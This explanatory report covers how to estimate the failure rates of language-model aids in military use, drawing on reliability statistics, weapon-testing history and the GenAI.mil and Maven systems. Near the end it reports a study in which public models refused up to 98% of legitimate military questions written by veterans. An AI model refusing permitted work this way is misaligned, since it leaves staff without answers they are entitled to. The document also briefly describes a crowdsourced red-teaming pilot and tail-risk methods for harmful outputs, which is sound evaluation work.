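Failures tend to cluster, which makes repeated runs less informative but also lets researchers find rare failures with fewer runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) first consider ordinary sampling. If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, they would need about ten million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

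In a study of school arithmetic problems written as templates with changeable names and numbers, a few values caused most of the failures across about 100,000 versions of each template. In one template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when a fraction in the problem was 2/7. The study's method automates importance sampling by shifting the sampling, over several rounds, towards values that appear in failures.

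In the best case, this method took 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. For every other combination of model and template, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 17 or less, and in some cases not at all. The reduction also depended on taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. The method assumes that every version of a template is equally likely. This is true by construction for the templates, which draw from a list of possible values, but no such list exists for the cell's demands.

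*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary runs will contain no harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Because it makes no assumption about which prompts users send, it does not estimate how often the dangerous prompt will arrive.

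In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict, from a test of a few hundred or a thousand prompts, how a model will behave over many thousands of demands. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it never does so in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities.

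The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in the worst prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred produces the output once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in a thousand produces it once in 1,000. Written as powers of 10, the number of tries has gone from an exponent of 4 to an exponent of 3, which is 0.75 times as large. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again, giving 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the output about once in 180 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 49. A test of a thousand prompts probably wouldn't include either of these prompts.

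Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested the method on them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Because each forecast depends on ten prompts, a different test set can change it considerably.

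A factor of ten is a wide margin for an acceptance decision, but a headquarters could still use the forecast to judge whether to expect a grave error once a month or once in several years. The forecast also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, though they note that adversaries adapt and users find new uses for a model. A forecast based on garrison use would therefore not carry over to combat.

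### Judges who miss failures

The calculation so far assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 70%, an aid with failure probability p produces a recorded failure with probability 0.7p, so a run of clean tests bounds 0.7p instead of p. If that bound is 1.0%, the bound on p is 1.0% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. To bring the bound on p back to 1.0%, the testers need 427 clean tests instead of 299.

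The 70% is an estimate. If testers gave the judge 50 summaries they knew to be faulty and it caught 35, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58%, which would raise the bound to about 1.7%. The estimate also depends on which faults the testers chose. A judge that caught every invented fact but only 40% of omissions, such as the damaged bridge, would average 70% if the two kinds were equally common. For omissions alone, a clean-test bound of 1.0% would become 2.5%.

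False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, even a flawless aid will almost certainly fail a test that allows no failures in 300 answers. The testers can remove these false alarms by having an expert recheck every rejected answer. Missed failures remain among the accepted answers, which nobody rechecks unless the testers also audit a sample of them.

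A hand audit is also limited by its sample size. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 judged answers. Even if all 100 labels were right, up to 3% of the other labels could be wrong, which is more than the 1.3% rate of harmful answers for GPT-OSS-20B.

Judging errors add to the effect of repeated runs. Suppose the cell's aid passes all 3,000 runs of the 100 scenarios, the correlation is 0.5, and the judge catches 70% of failures. Testers who ignored both problems would report a failure probability below 0.1%. Allowing for both raises the bound to about 2.2%.

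## How armed forces set test conditions, and what their language-model tests sample

A test result describes performance in the field only if the test resembled field conditions. For vehicles, radios and guns, the US armed forces have a document meant to match the two, the operational mode summary/mission profile, usually called the mission profile.

### What a mission profile contains

According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the Pentagon develops reliable equipment, a mission profile defines the environment and stress a system is expected to meet in the field. It covers the length of the scenarios, the order of the missions and the opportunities for maintenance. The operational mode summary gives the expected mix of missions and the share of time or distance in each kind of condition, while the mission profile in the narrow sense describes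 a mission from beginning to end. In the Army, the combat developer, the organisation that represents the soldiers who will use the system, writes both while drawing up the requirements.

Testers use these figures to plan a reliability test. If a truck's profile puts 30% of its distance off the road, a 10,000-kilometre test should include 3,000 kilometres off the road. The document is therefore an operational profile that counts kilometres, hours or rounds fired instead of demands. Its writers begin before the system exists, so they have to forecast how it will be used.

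The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the final tests before full production. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without a failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the gun must average 62.5 hours between failures. The requirement depends on the length of the mission, since the same gun would have only a 56% chance of completing 36 hours without a failure.

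A similar requirement for the intelligence cell's aid might be a 75% chance of getting through a shift of thirty demands without a failure. That allows a failure probability of about 0.95% per demand. The aid in the garrison example has a failure probability of 2.7%, nearly three times that limit. If the officers sent sixty demands in a shift, the limit would fall to about 0.48%. The requirement therefore needs to state how many demands officers send in a shift, as well as what kinds.

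Tests long enough to support such requirements are expensive. In a DOT&E example, a test that allows one failure must run for 7,780 miles to keep the chance of accepting a bad system at 10%, and it still rejects a good system 58% of the time. Allowing five failures lengthens the test to 18,550 miles and lowers the chance of rejecting a good system to 32%. A method that also counts evidence from earlier tests needs only 2,940 miles for the one-failure test and rejects a good system 5% of the time. The reduction in miles depends on how well the earlier tests represent actual use, and DOT&E tells testers not to pool results from different tests and take an average.

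Developmental tests, which engineers run while they are still improving a design, often give results that are too favourable. The National Research Council compared them with operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, for 44 Army systems between 1995 and 2004. The estimates from operational tests tended to be considerably lower. The council suggests four reasons: developmental tests tend to use highly trained operators, they leave out the enemy, the operators often know what will happen next, and computer simulations stand in for some of the system's functions.

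At least two of these reasons could apply to a language-model aid. Unlike a duty officer on a night shift, the engineers who test the aid know which phrasings work and may write each question with a particular document in mind.

The council points out that operational tests exercise a system only in particular scenarios, which testers take largely from the mission profile, so a good result is little evidence of how the system will perform in other kinds of use. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's training university for buyers of equipment, calls for a test plan that stresses the system to at least the limits of its mission profile, and for some systems beyond them. Testing at the limits helps when the profile has the right conditions in the wrong proportions, but not much when the profile omits a condition, as two well-documented failures show.

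### A rifle and its gunpowder

In the 1960s, the US Army accepted the XM16E1, its first version of the M16 rifle, based on tests with one type of gunpowder, but then issued ammunition that mostly contained another. The Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) gives the Army's account and includes the panel's answers to the findings of a House of Representatives subcommittee that investigated the rifle in 1967.

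The original cartridges contained a DuPont powder made of small extruded tubes. The first military specification required that powder, a set bullet speed and a maximum chamber pressure. When the Army wanted ammunition in quantity, DuPont said it could not meet the speed and pressure requirements. In 1964, the Army approved a second powder, Olin Mathieson's ball powder, which has roughly spherical grains. The tests that led to this approval did not consider how fast the rifle would fire. The panel found no record of adequate testing to support the change.

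The rifle fired faster than its specification allowed when it used ball powder, and a representative of Colt's, the manufacturer, told the military's technical committee so in March 1964. Colt's also told the Army that more than half of its rifles would fail the rate-of-fire test if it had to use both powders, and the Army allowed it to test with the DuPont type alone. By September 1966, troops in Vietnam had fired about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them with ball powder. The panel agreed with the subcommittee on all these points. The test therefore left out the powder used in about 90% of rounds fired, and reweighting the results could not have corrected for that.

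TIME's *Defense Powder Pains*, a news report from the period, called the powder the root of the rifle's trouble. The panel agreed that ball powder contributed most to the total number of malfunctions, because a high rate of fire caused cartridges to feed badly. But it attributed the most serious malfunction, failure to eject a spent cartridge case, to poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers.

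The Army had also got cleaning conditions wrong. The rifle's designer and an Air Force marksmanship unit had said that soldiers would need a special brush for the chamber, and the Army's headquarters for equipment knew this by June 1963. The Army did not award a contract for the brush until May 1966, and some riflemen in Vietnam still had none in February 1968. Inadequate cleaning accounted for about 78% of the malfunctions reported during troop training at Fort Polk, according to *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968).

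Bruno and colleagues also compiled reliability figures from every source they could find. The table's last column adds the chance of at least one malfunction in 200 rounds, assuming malfunctions are independent.

| Source of data | Rounds per malfunction | Chance of a malfunction in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Factory firing tests before delivery | 1,922 | 10% |
| Endurance test | 3,040 | 6% |
| Troop training | 2,293 | 8% |
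| Evaluation in Panama | 296 | 49% |
| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 | 2% |

The rifle in Panama malfunctioned more than six times as often as the factory tests suggested. The best figure came from the war itself, but it assumes that soldiers reported every malfunction, an assumption Bruno and colleagues called questionable. A soldier who clears a jam under fire has little reason to report it afterwards. An intelligence cell that counts only complaints about its decision aid would miss unreported failures in the same way.

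The powder comparison later reversed when Colt's designed a new buffer, a part that slows the rifle's action. Bruno and colleagues found that rifles with the new buffer were more reliable with ball powder than with the DuPont type. A result for one powder therefore applied only to a particular configuration of the rifle. The Army had no regular test of rifles and ammunition together, and the study recommended that it start one with both new and stockpiled items.

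### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a small software error that grew the longer the system ran.

The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict a target's next position, the computer converted that count into a 24-bit number, losing a little precision. The loss grew with the count. After detecting a possible Scud, the radar searched only the range gate, the part of the sky where the software expected the missile to appear next. An error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

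| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its size and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted five times as far.

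The Patriot's designers built it for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected crews to move it after a few hours so that the enemy would not find it. In the Gulf, crews generally kept it in one place and used it against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The gate's shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time. By GAO's figures, four hours of running would move the gate by about 11 metres for the fastest target in the original design, less than a tenth of the shift that makes the system lose a Scud. Thousands of simulated engagements within those limits could have passed without revealing the fault.

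On 11 February, the Army's project office learned from data recorded by Israeli Patriot crews that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials thought this was atypical because they assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how many hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

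Restarting the system every few hours would also have prevented the failure, and it took at most 90 seconds. The crews had no reason to do this because nobody had told them how long the system could safely run. The Army also had poor information about how its crews used the system. US commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

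The time since the last restart was part of the demand, in the sense used for the intelligence cell. A language-model aid's performance could similarly depend on how long it has been running. If testers start every test with a fresh conversation but the night shift keeps one open until morning, the tests leave out the long conversations in which earlier material may interfere with an answer.

### Designed experiments

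Testers who worry about missing an important condition can use a designed experiment, in which they choose several factors, such as terrain or workload, and a few levels of each, then run the system under planned combinations of them. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator for reliability and data science at the Army Evaluation Center, writes in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025) that DOT&E set standards for this kind of testing in 2009 and the Department of Defense restated them in 2024. DOT&E's *TEMP Guidebook 3.1* (2017), which tells programme offices how to write a test plan, has sections on designed experiments and on software-intensive systems.

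A small hypothetical experiment on the cell's aid shows why testers like the method. They vary whether the patrol reports are typed or scanned and whether the reports agree or conflict. They run 100 demands in each of the four combinations and record these failure rates.

| | Reports agree | Reports conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Typed reports | 1% | 5% |
| Scanned reports | 3% | 31% |

If the testers had varied one factor at a time, starting from typed reports that agree, they would have found that scanning adds two percentage points to the failure rate and conflict adds four. They might then have predicted a failure rate of about 7% for scanned reports that conflict. The experiment found a much higher rate, perhaps because the aid cannot resolve a conflict when it has misread one side of it. All 400 runs also contribute to the estimate for each factor, since half use scanned reports and half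 use conflicting ones.

The four rates average 10%, but that figure reflects the proportions the testers chose, as does the score on the test split equally among the cell's three types of task. To get a failure probability per demand, the testers would need to know each combination's share of use.

An aid's failure rate depends on how often factors occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Suppose the cell's logs show that 10% of its demands involve scanned reports and 10% involve conflicting ones. If the two are unrelated, 1% of demands involve both, and the aid fails on about 1.8% of all demands. If all the conflicts come from a partner force that sends scanned reports, 10% of demands involve both, and the aid fails on 4.0%. To distinguish these cases, the logs would have to record which demands had both features. A mission profile has the same problem if it lists the shares of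 time spent in heat and in dust but not the share spent in both.

Testers can also learn useful things without knowing how often each scenario will occur. The National Research Council gives the example of a new system that is clearly better than the old one in every scenario except one, where it is clearly worse. A commander could use that result to decide when to keep using the old system. The council also suggests adding runs to an operational test wherever engineers have recently repaired a fault, even though the test will then no longer match the proportions in the mission profile. If the testers record the departure, they can correct for it when they estimate the overall failure rate.

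O'Brien describes another kind of test, "free play", in which users work without a script and observers label each result with the conditions that applied. Unlike a designed experiment, free play produces a record of how often each condition occurred, but those frequencies are specific to the exercise, whose planners decided how many reports would conflict.

### Official guidance on language models

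The main US guidance on testing military AI during development is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). The department says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons that include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, the complexity and opacity of some models, and outputs that depend on training data. Developers also change their systems quickly. As a result, testers and executives find it harder to generalise from particular tests.

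Some of these reasons matter less for a reliability estimate than for other purposes. The upper confidence bound from a test of 300 demands, drawn at random from the true mix, is calculated the same way whether the system has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Sampling is meant for systems that nobody can test exhaustively, but it requires a stable configuration and a known mix of demands. Rapid change undermines the stable configuration, and the department's list of difficulties does not include the need to know the mix.

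The guidebook comes closest to addressing use in its advice on the concept of employment, the plan for how forces will use a system. The department wants testers involved early enough to help shape that plan, and their measurements to inform it. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour. These methods suit components with precise specifications, and the cell's summaries have no such specifications.

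The guidebook says little about language models. It mentions them as an example of models that may have billions of parameters, and the department leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases. It has a section on the test strategy frameworks of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and operational testing. An evaluator can use these areas to organise a test programme, but still has to find out what the users will ask.

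In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive called JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It sets out how the ministry should govern AI and apply its ethical principles throughout a system's life. It mainly covers responsibilities and processes, so a project team that follows it will know who must accept the risk of using an aid but will have to work out the aid's pattern of use itself.

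O'Brien offers the most detailed list of conditions for language models, assuming a document-searching system like the cell's aid. The list groups factors by users, their tasks, the documents, the system itself and the answers. User factors include expertise, workload and the time available. Prompt factors include jargon, typing errors, false assumptions and requests with several instructions. Document factors include scan quality, tables that run sideways across a page, and whether a newer document has replaced an older one.

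Several of the proposed tests target known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to agree with its user. O'Brien suggests prompts to which the correct answer is "no", prompts that contain a false claim or a negation such as "except", and questions that the documents cannot answer. Another set would ask for the same fact in both directions, because a model that has learned that A is B may fail when someone asks what B is. These tests are designed to find faults, so they do not measure how often officers include false claims in their questions.

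O'Brien warns that the number of factors quickly makes full testing infeasible. Six factors on the list are the user's expertise (three levels), the user's workload (four), the time available (three), the type of jargon (four), the quality of the scans (four), and whether the collection covers the topic (two). Together they make 1,152 combinations. Running 300 tests of each, enough to support a failure rate below 1% if none fails, would take 345,600 tests. At 20 minutes per answer, expert judges would need nearly sixty working years to check them.

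Evaluators therefore have to choose, and O'Brien advises them to set priorities according to the experiment's design, the range of operational conditions, the needs of the people who will use the results, and the available resources. Evaluators need some knowledge of use to determine the range of operational conditions and to reproduce a few of the levels. Two factors, workload and time available, each have a level labelled "typical", which evaluators cannot reproduce without finding out what a normal shift is like.

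O'Brien also sets two statistical conditions for pass-or-fail scoring. The tests must be independent, so evaluators should make sure that one prompt does not remain in the model's working context and influence the next. They must also be interchangeable, which O'Brien proposes to achieve by controlling the factors, but this gives a failure rate for only one set of conditions. Evaluators who know the profile can instead draw demands from it independently and at random. The demands will differ in difficulty, but each draw has the same chance of producing a failure, so the calculations still hold for the whole mix.

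O'Brien considers public benchmarks useful for comparing models, roughly as developmental tests are, but warns that a model may have seen the questions during training. Evaluators can avoid this by writing their own questions. O'Brien also advises them to consider using a panel of experts, instead of another language model, to grade summaries and other tasks that need judgement.

### Four published tests

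Several organisations have published tests of language models on military or closely related work. In each of the four discussed here, the testers chose the subject matter, and the results measure performance on a different set of requests from those a headquarters would send.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI released the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark in 2025. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation between states, and alliances. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also showed biases about particular countries, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States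 and the United Kingdom.

The scenarios measure a model's preferences, and most have no single correct answer, so the results are not failure rates. To calculate a failure rate, a headquarters would have to decide which recommendations count as failures, and these might include overly passive recommendations as well as aggressive ones. Comparing countries works like a designed experiment because it shows how a single factor changes the answer. But the figures come from crises that scholars of international relations thought worth studying. A planning cell might ask about such crises every day, but a staff that mostly asks for summaries might never do so.

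In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), EdgeRunner AI, a US company that makes models to run on local military computers, trained a small open model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It also created four test sets, covering combat arms, combat medics, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Its model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in all but two comparisons. GPT-5 did better on the combat medic set at its high reasoning setting and on the general knowledge set at its low setting.

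The company reports these comparisons at a statistical confidence of at least 95%, but that confidence applies only to questions similar to those in the tests. A high score for military knowledge shows that the model will probably understand the vocabulary of patrol reports, but not how often it will fail when the cell's aid must reconcile reports that arrived an hour ago. The company chose the training material and the test topics, so the tests may favour areas in which it trained the model.

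EdgeRunner's *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) examined a narrower problem, that models trained to avoid harmful subjects may refuse legitimate military questions about violence, terrorism or weapons. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of questions, and the company tried them on 31 public models and three military ones. The highest refusal rate was about 98%. EdgeRunner's test counted refusals as failures, whereas Broadwater's test of harmful requests counted them as correct, so a cautious model could score very badly on the first and very well on the second.

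Veterans are well placed to know what soldiers need to ask, so this test set is more credible than one written by people with no military experience. But the 98% refusal rate applies only to the kind of questions they wrote. If such questions made up 2% of a cell's demands, refusing them at that rate would add about two percentage points to the cell's failure probability. If they made up 20%, as they might in a unit that plans attacks, it would add almost twenty.

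The fourth test involved real military staff. CDAO and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot of crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people try to make a system misbehave, focused on military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to results CDAO announced in January 2025.

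The participants knew the work and the two uses were realistic, so the pilot probably came closer to actual demands than the other three tests. But the participants were looking for problems, so the 800 findings do not show how often the models would fail in routine use. A clinician summarising a patient's notes during ordinary work asks for different things and may be less likely to notice when the summary leaves out an allergy.

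## What a fielded model receives as input

The testers in those four cases chose the requests themselves. In service, the requests come from staff, and the words that staff type are a small part of what the model reads. The rest comes from developers, document collections, sensors and other programs. A fair amount is public about two systems that the Pentagon runs. GenAI.mil is a general assistant for its whole workforce. The Maven Smart System is a command and targeting platform that US forces used with Anthropic's model Claude during the 2026 war with Iran.

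### The parts of one request

The duty officer in the intelligence cell types nine words: "What has changed on the northern road since yesterday?" The aid's software then assembles the full input. The word counts in this table are invented.

| Part of the input | Words | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 500 | The developers |
| The question | 9 | The duty officer |
| Earlier conversation | 1,200 | The officer and the model |
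| Retrieved passages | 3,000 | Patrols and other units |
| Message and sensor feeds | 800 | Radios, radars, drones |
| Output of other software | 400 | Other programs, including other AI models |

The officer's question makes up about one in every 650 words of the model's input. A tester who collects officers' questions and runs them without the rest of that input has sampled prompts, which are only parts of demands.

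The standing instructions set the model's task, format and limits. They stay the same from one request to the next until someone edits them, and a careful developer keeps every version. On GenAI.mil, users write instructions too. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs, which are assistants that a user sets up in advance for a particular job. The portal's version of Grok offers "reusable playbooks", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Users have also built agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil within six months of its launch. Because a configuration includes its instructions, each agent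 is, strictly speaking, a separate configuration, and a pass rate for the plain assistant may not hold for it.

The user's prompt varies with the person, the hour and the task, and whether anyone keeps it depends on the rules. Under the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), system owners must have tools to capture and store prompts and outputs as potential records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers all federal agencies and leaves more to judgement. An agency may decide, for example, that staff who handle freedom-of-information requests must save the prompts they used to search for documents. But using AI does not by itself create a record, and use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without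 creating records, memo says*. These rules are meant to document government decisions, so the resulting archives may leave out much of the casual use that a profile has to count.

A model's input includes its own earlier answers in the conversation. If its first answer put the damaged bridge on the wrong road, that error is still in the input when the officer asks the next question. GenAI.mil keeps persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Replaying a saved history is a flawed test of a new configuration, because the new model receives the old model's answers and the officer's follow-up questions to them.

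Retrieved passages change whenever the document collection does, so the officer could type the same nine words on two successive nights and the model would receive different reports. On GenAI.mil, the passages can come from user uploads or the web, and CDAO is adding a collection of more than 50,000 defence policy documents. To reproduce a demand, a tester needs the passages the model received at the time, so a log of only the question and answer is not enough.

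The documents a model receives can also be wrong. On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If a language model faithfully summarised an outdated record like the one reported to have caused the strike, the summary would match its source but fail to give the commander the information needed. Assessors have to decide in advance whether their test of the system covers the accuracy of the documents.

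Message and sensor feeds reach a language model only after another program has turned them into text or images. A radar track might become a line with a time, a position and a speed. A drone video might become a few still frames, or a list of objects detected by a separate computer-vision model. Any mistakes the other program makes become part of the language model's input. If a vision model mislabels one vehicle in twenty, independently of the others, and an officer asks for a summary of thirty detections, at least one label will be wrong in 79% of such requests.

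Ordinary software also adds route calculations, unit rosters or ranked lists of options to the input. The programs that produce feeds and calculations may keep their own data, but a tester needs the exact text or image that reached the model. That record exists only if the aid's owner saves the whole assembled input, which takes much more storage than the prompt alone.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to a Pentagon post cited by CDO Magazine. The number of users was almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It was still 1.7 million in late September, when a senior official said about half a million people seemed to use generative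 AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which is higher than the 1.7 million total (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These officials cannot all have been counting the same thing. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). If each of them sent one prompt a day, they would send 57 million prompts in 38 days, but the platform took more than five months to reach that total. The average user had sent about 44 prompts in all by May. Michael's figure was probably closer to the number of people who had ever tried the service.

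An input profile depends more on who sends the prompts than on how many users there are. Suppose the half-million regular users each send 40 prompts a month and the other 1.2 million each send two. The regular users, under a third of the total, then send 89% of the prompts. A survey that weighted every user equally would mostly describe the people who send two prompts a month.

Officials describe the work in broad terms. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's announcement, which lists planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent's source at OpenAI mentioned filling out travel forms. The portal accepts sensitive unclassified information, and the Pentagon plans to put the same kind of model on its secret and top-secret networks, where the documents and questions will presumably differ. The Pentagon has not published what share of prompts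 involves each kind of task, or how often users attach files.

GenAI.mil also offers several vendors' models. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. The aim, according to Vincent, is for staff to match each model's strengths to specialised missions. If they do, each model will have a different input profile. One might receive most of the code and another most of the long reports, so differences in complaint rates would partly reflect differences in workload. An assessor would need to know each model's mix of inputs, because a single test set built to match the portal's average mix could misjudge all three.

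### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to identify objects in drone video. Palantir has since built it into a platform that brings many sources of military data onto one map and lets users assign a weapon to a target and watch the result. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, is the fullest public description. US Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, was feeding 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably.

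Language models were added later. CSIS describes one tool for asking questions about documents that users upload, another for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and a third for building functions without writing code. A library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies also uses a language model. In one of Palantir's published examples, an outside AI system detected objects, Maven passed the detections to an agent, and staff could then question the agent in plain English. A single request in that example contains a person's question, a program's standing instructions and another model's output.

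Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's analysis, by contrast, is that Claude did not recommend targets directly and served as an interface linking Maven's other modules, several of which are older than any language model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders asking the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, which is consistent with either account.

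A tester needs to know which role Claude had, because the inputs and failures differ. If it ranked targets, each input would contain the candidates and the criteria for ordering them, and a bad ranking would be a failure. If it passed requests between modules, the input would be a commander's sentence, and a failure might be a search of the wrong area. Defense One describes six steps in the targeting process: the commander's request for options, the lists of possible targets and protected buildings, the choice of munitions, legal advice, the war plan, and the orders to air units. A language model could help at any of them, and its inputs would differ at each. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war, though a spokesperson confirmed that Maven can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries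 or possible courses of action.

According to the spokesperson, Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens in one day at one point in the war. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The average that day was therefore somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens per account, or at least 150,000 words, which is more than anyone types in a day. Some of those tokens were the models' own writing, and software that resends the whole conversation with every question counts the same words many times. But the great majority of the input must have come from documents, feeds, instructions and agents, so a profile of what Maven's users type would describe a very small part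 of what its models read.

The range of users and tasks is still widening. In October 2026 the Marine Corps extended Maven Smart System accounts to personnel at every level of the covered commands, on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes plans to add supply chains, unit readiness and budgets. A logistics clerk asking about spare parts and a targeting officer asking about radar stations will then be using the same system, though its failure rates on their questions may be very different.

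CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, so its inputs presumably include reports in other formats and perhaps other languages. There is less public information on other countries' use. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off a user linked to Iran who had used its commercial service to track US naval forces, compile targeting material and research weaknesses in ships' systems. The article gives no indication of how often the user asked for each task.

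### Prompt, conversation or planning task

Counting demands requires deciding where each one ends. Suppose a planning staff sends 1,000 prompts in 200 conversations of five prompts each, covering 40 planning tasks. The judge finds 20 bad answers, each in a different conversation. In 12 of those conversations, the officer notices the error and gets a correct answer before finishing. The other eight end with the error uncorrected, and each affects a different plan.

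| Unit | What counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A bad answer | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Conversation | Any bad answer along the way | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Conversation | An error left at the end | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Planning task | An error in the plan | 8 of 40 | 20% |

All four rates describe the same month of work, but converting one into another requires knowing how the failures cluster. If the eight uncorrected errors had all affected the same two plans, the last rate would be 5%.

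The profile also depends on whether it counts conversations or prompts. Suppose that in 100 conversations, 90 are routine summaries that take one prompt each and 10 are reconciliations of conflicting reports that take ten prompts each. Reconciliations are then 10% of the conversations but 53% of the prompts. If the aid fails on 1% of summary prompts and 20% of reconciliation prompts, its failure rate per prompt is 11%. An assessor who weighted those two failure rates by share of conversations would wrongly get 2.9%.

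Zhao's example is a customer-service assistant for which one demand is a billing dispute. The dispute begins with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is referred to a person, gives up or reaches a preset length limit. The specification has to state whether a referral is acceptable and what the system forgets between conversations. An intelligence cell would need the same kind of rule. It might count a conversation as one demand, close it when the officer moves to a new subject or the shift ends, and treat an answer that sends the officer to the original reports as a success if those reports conflict.

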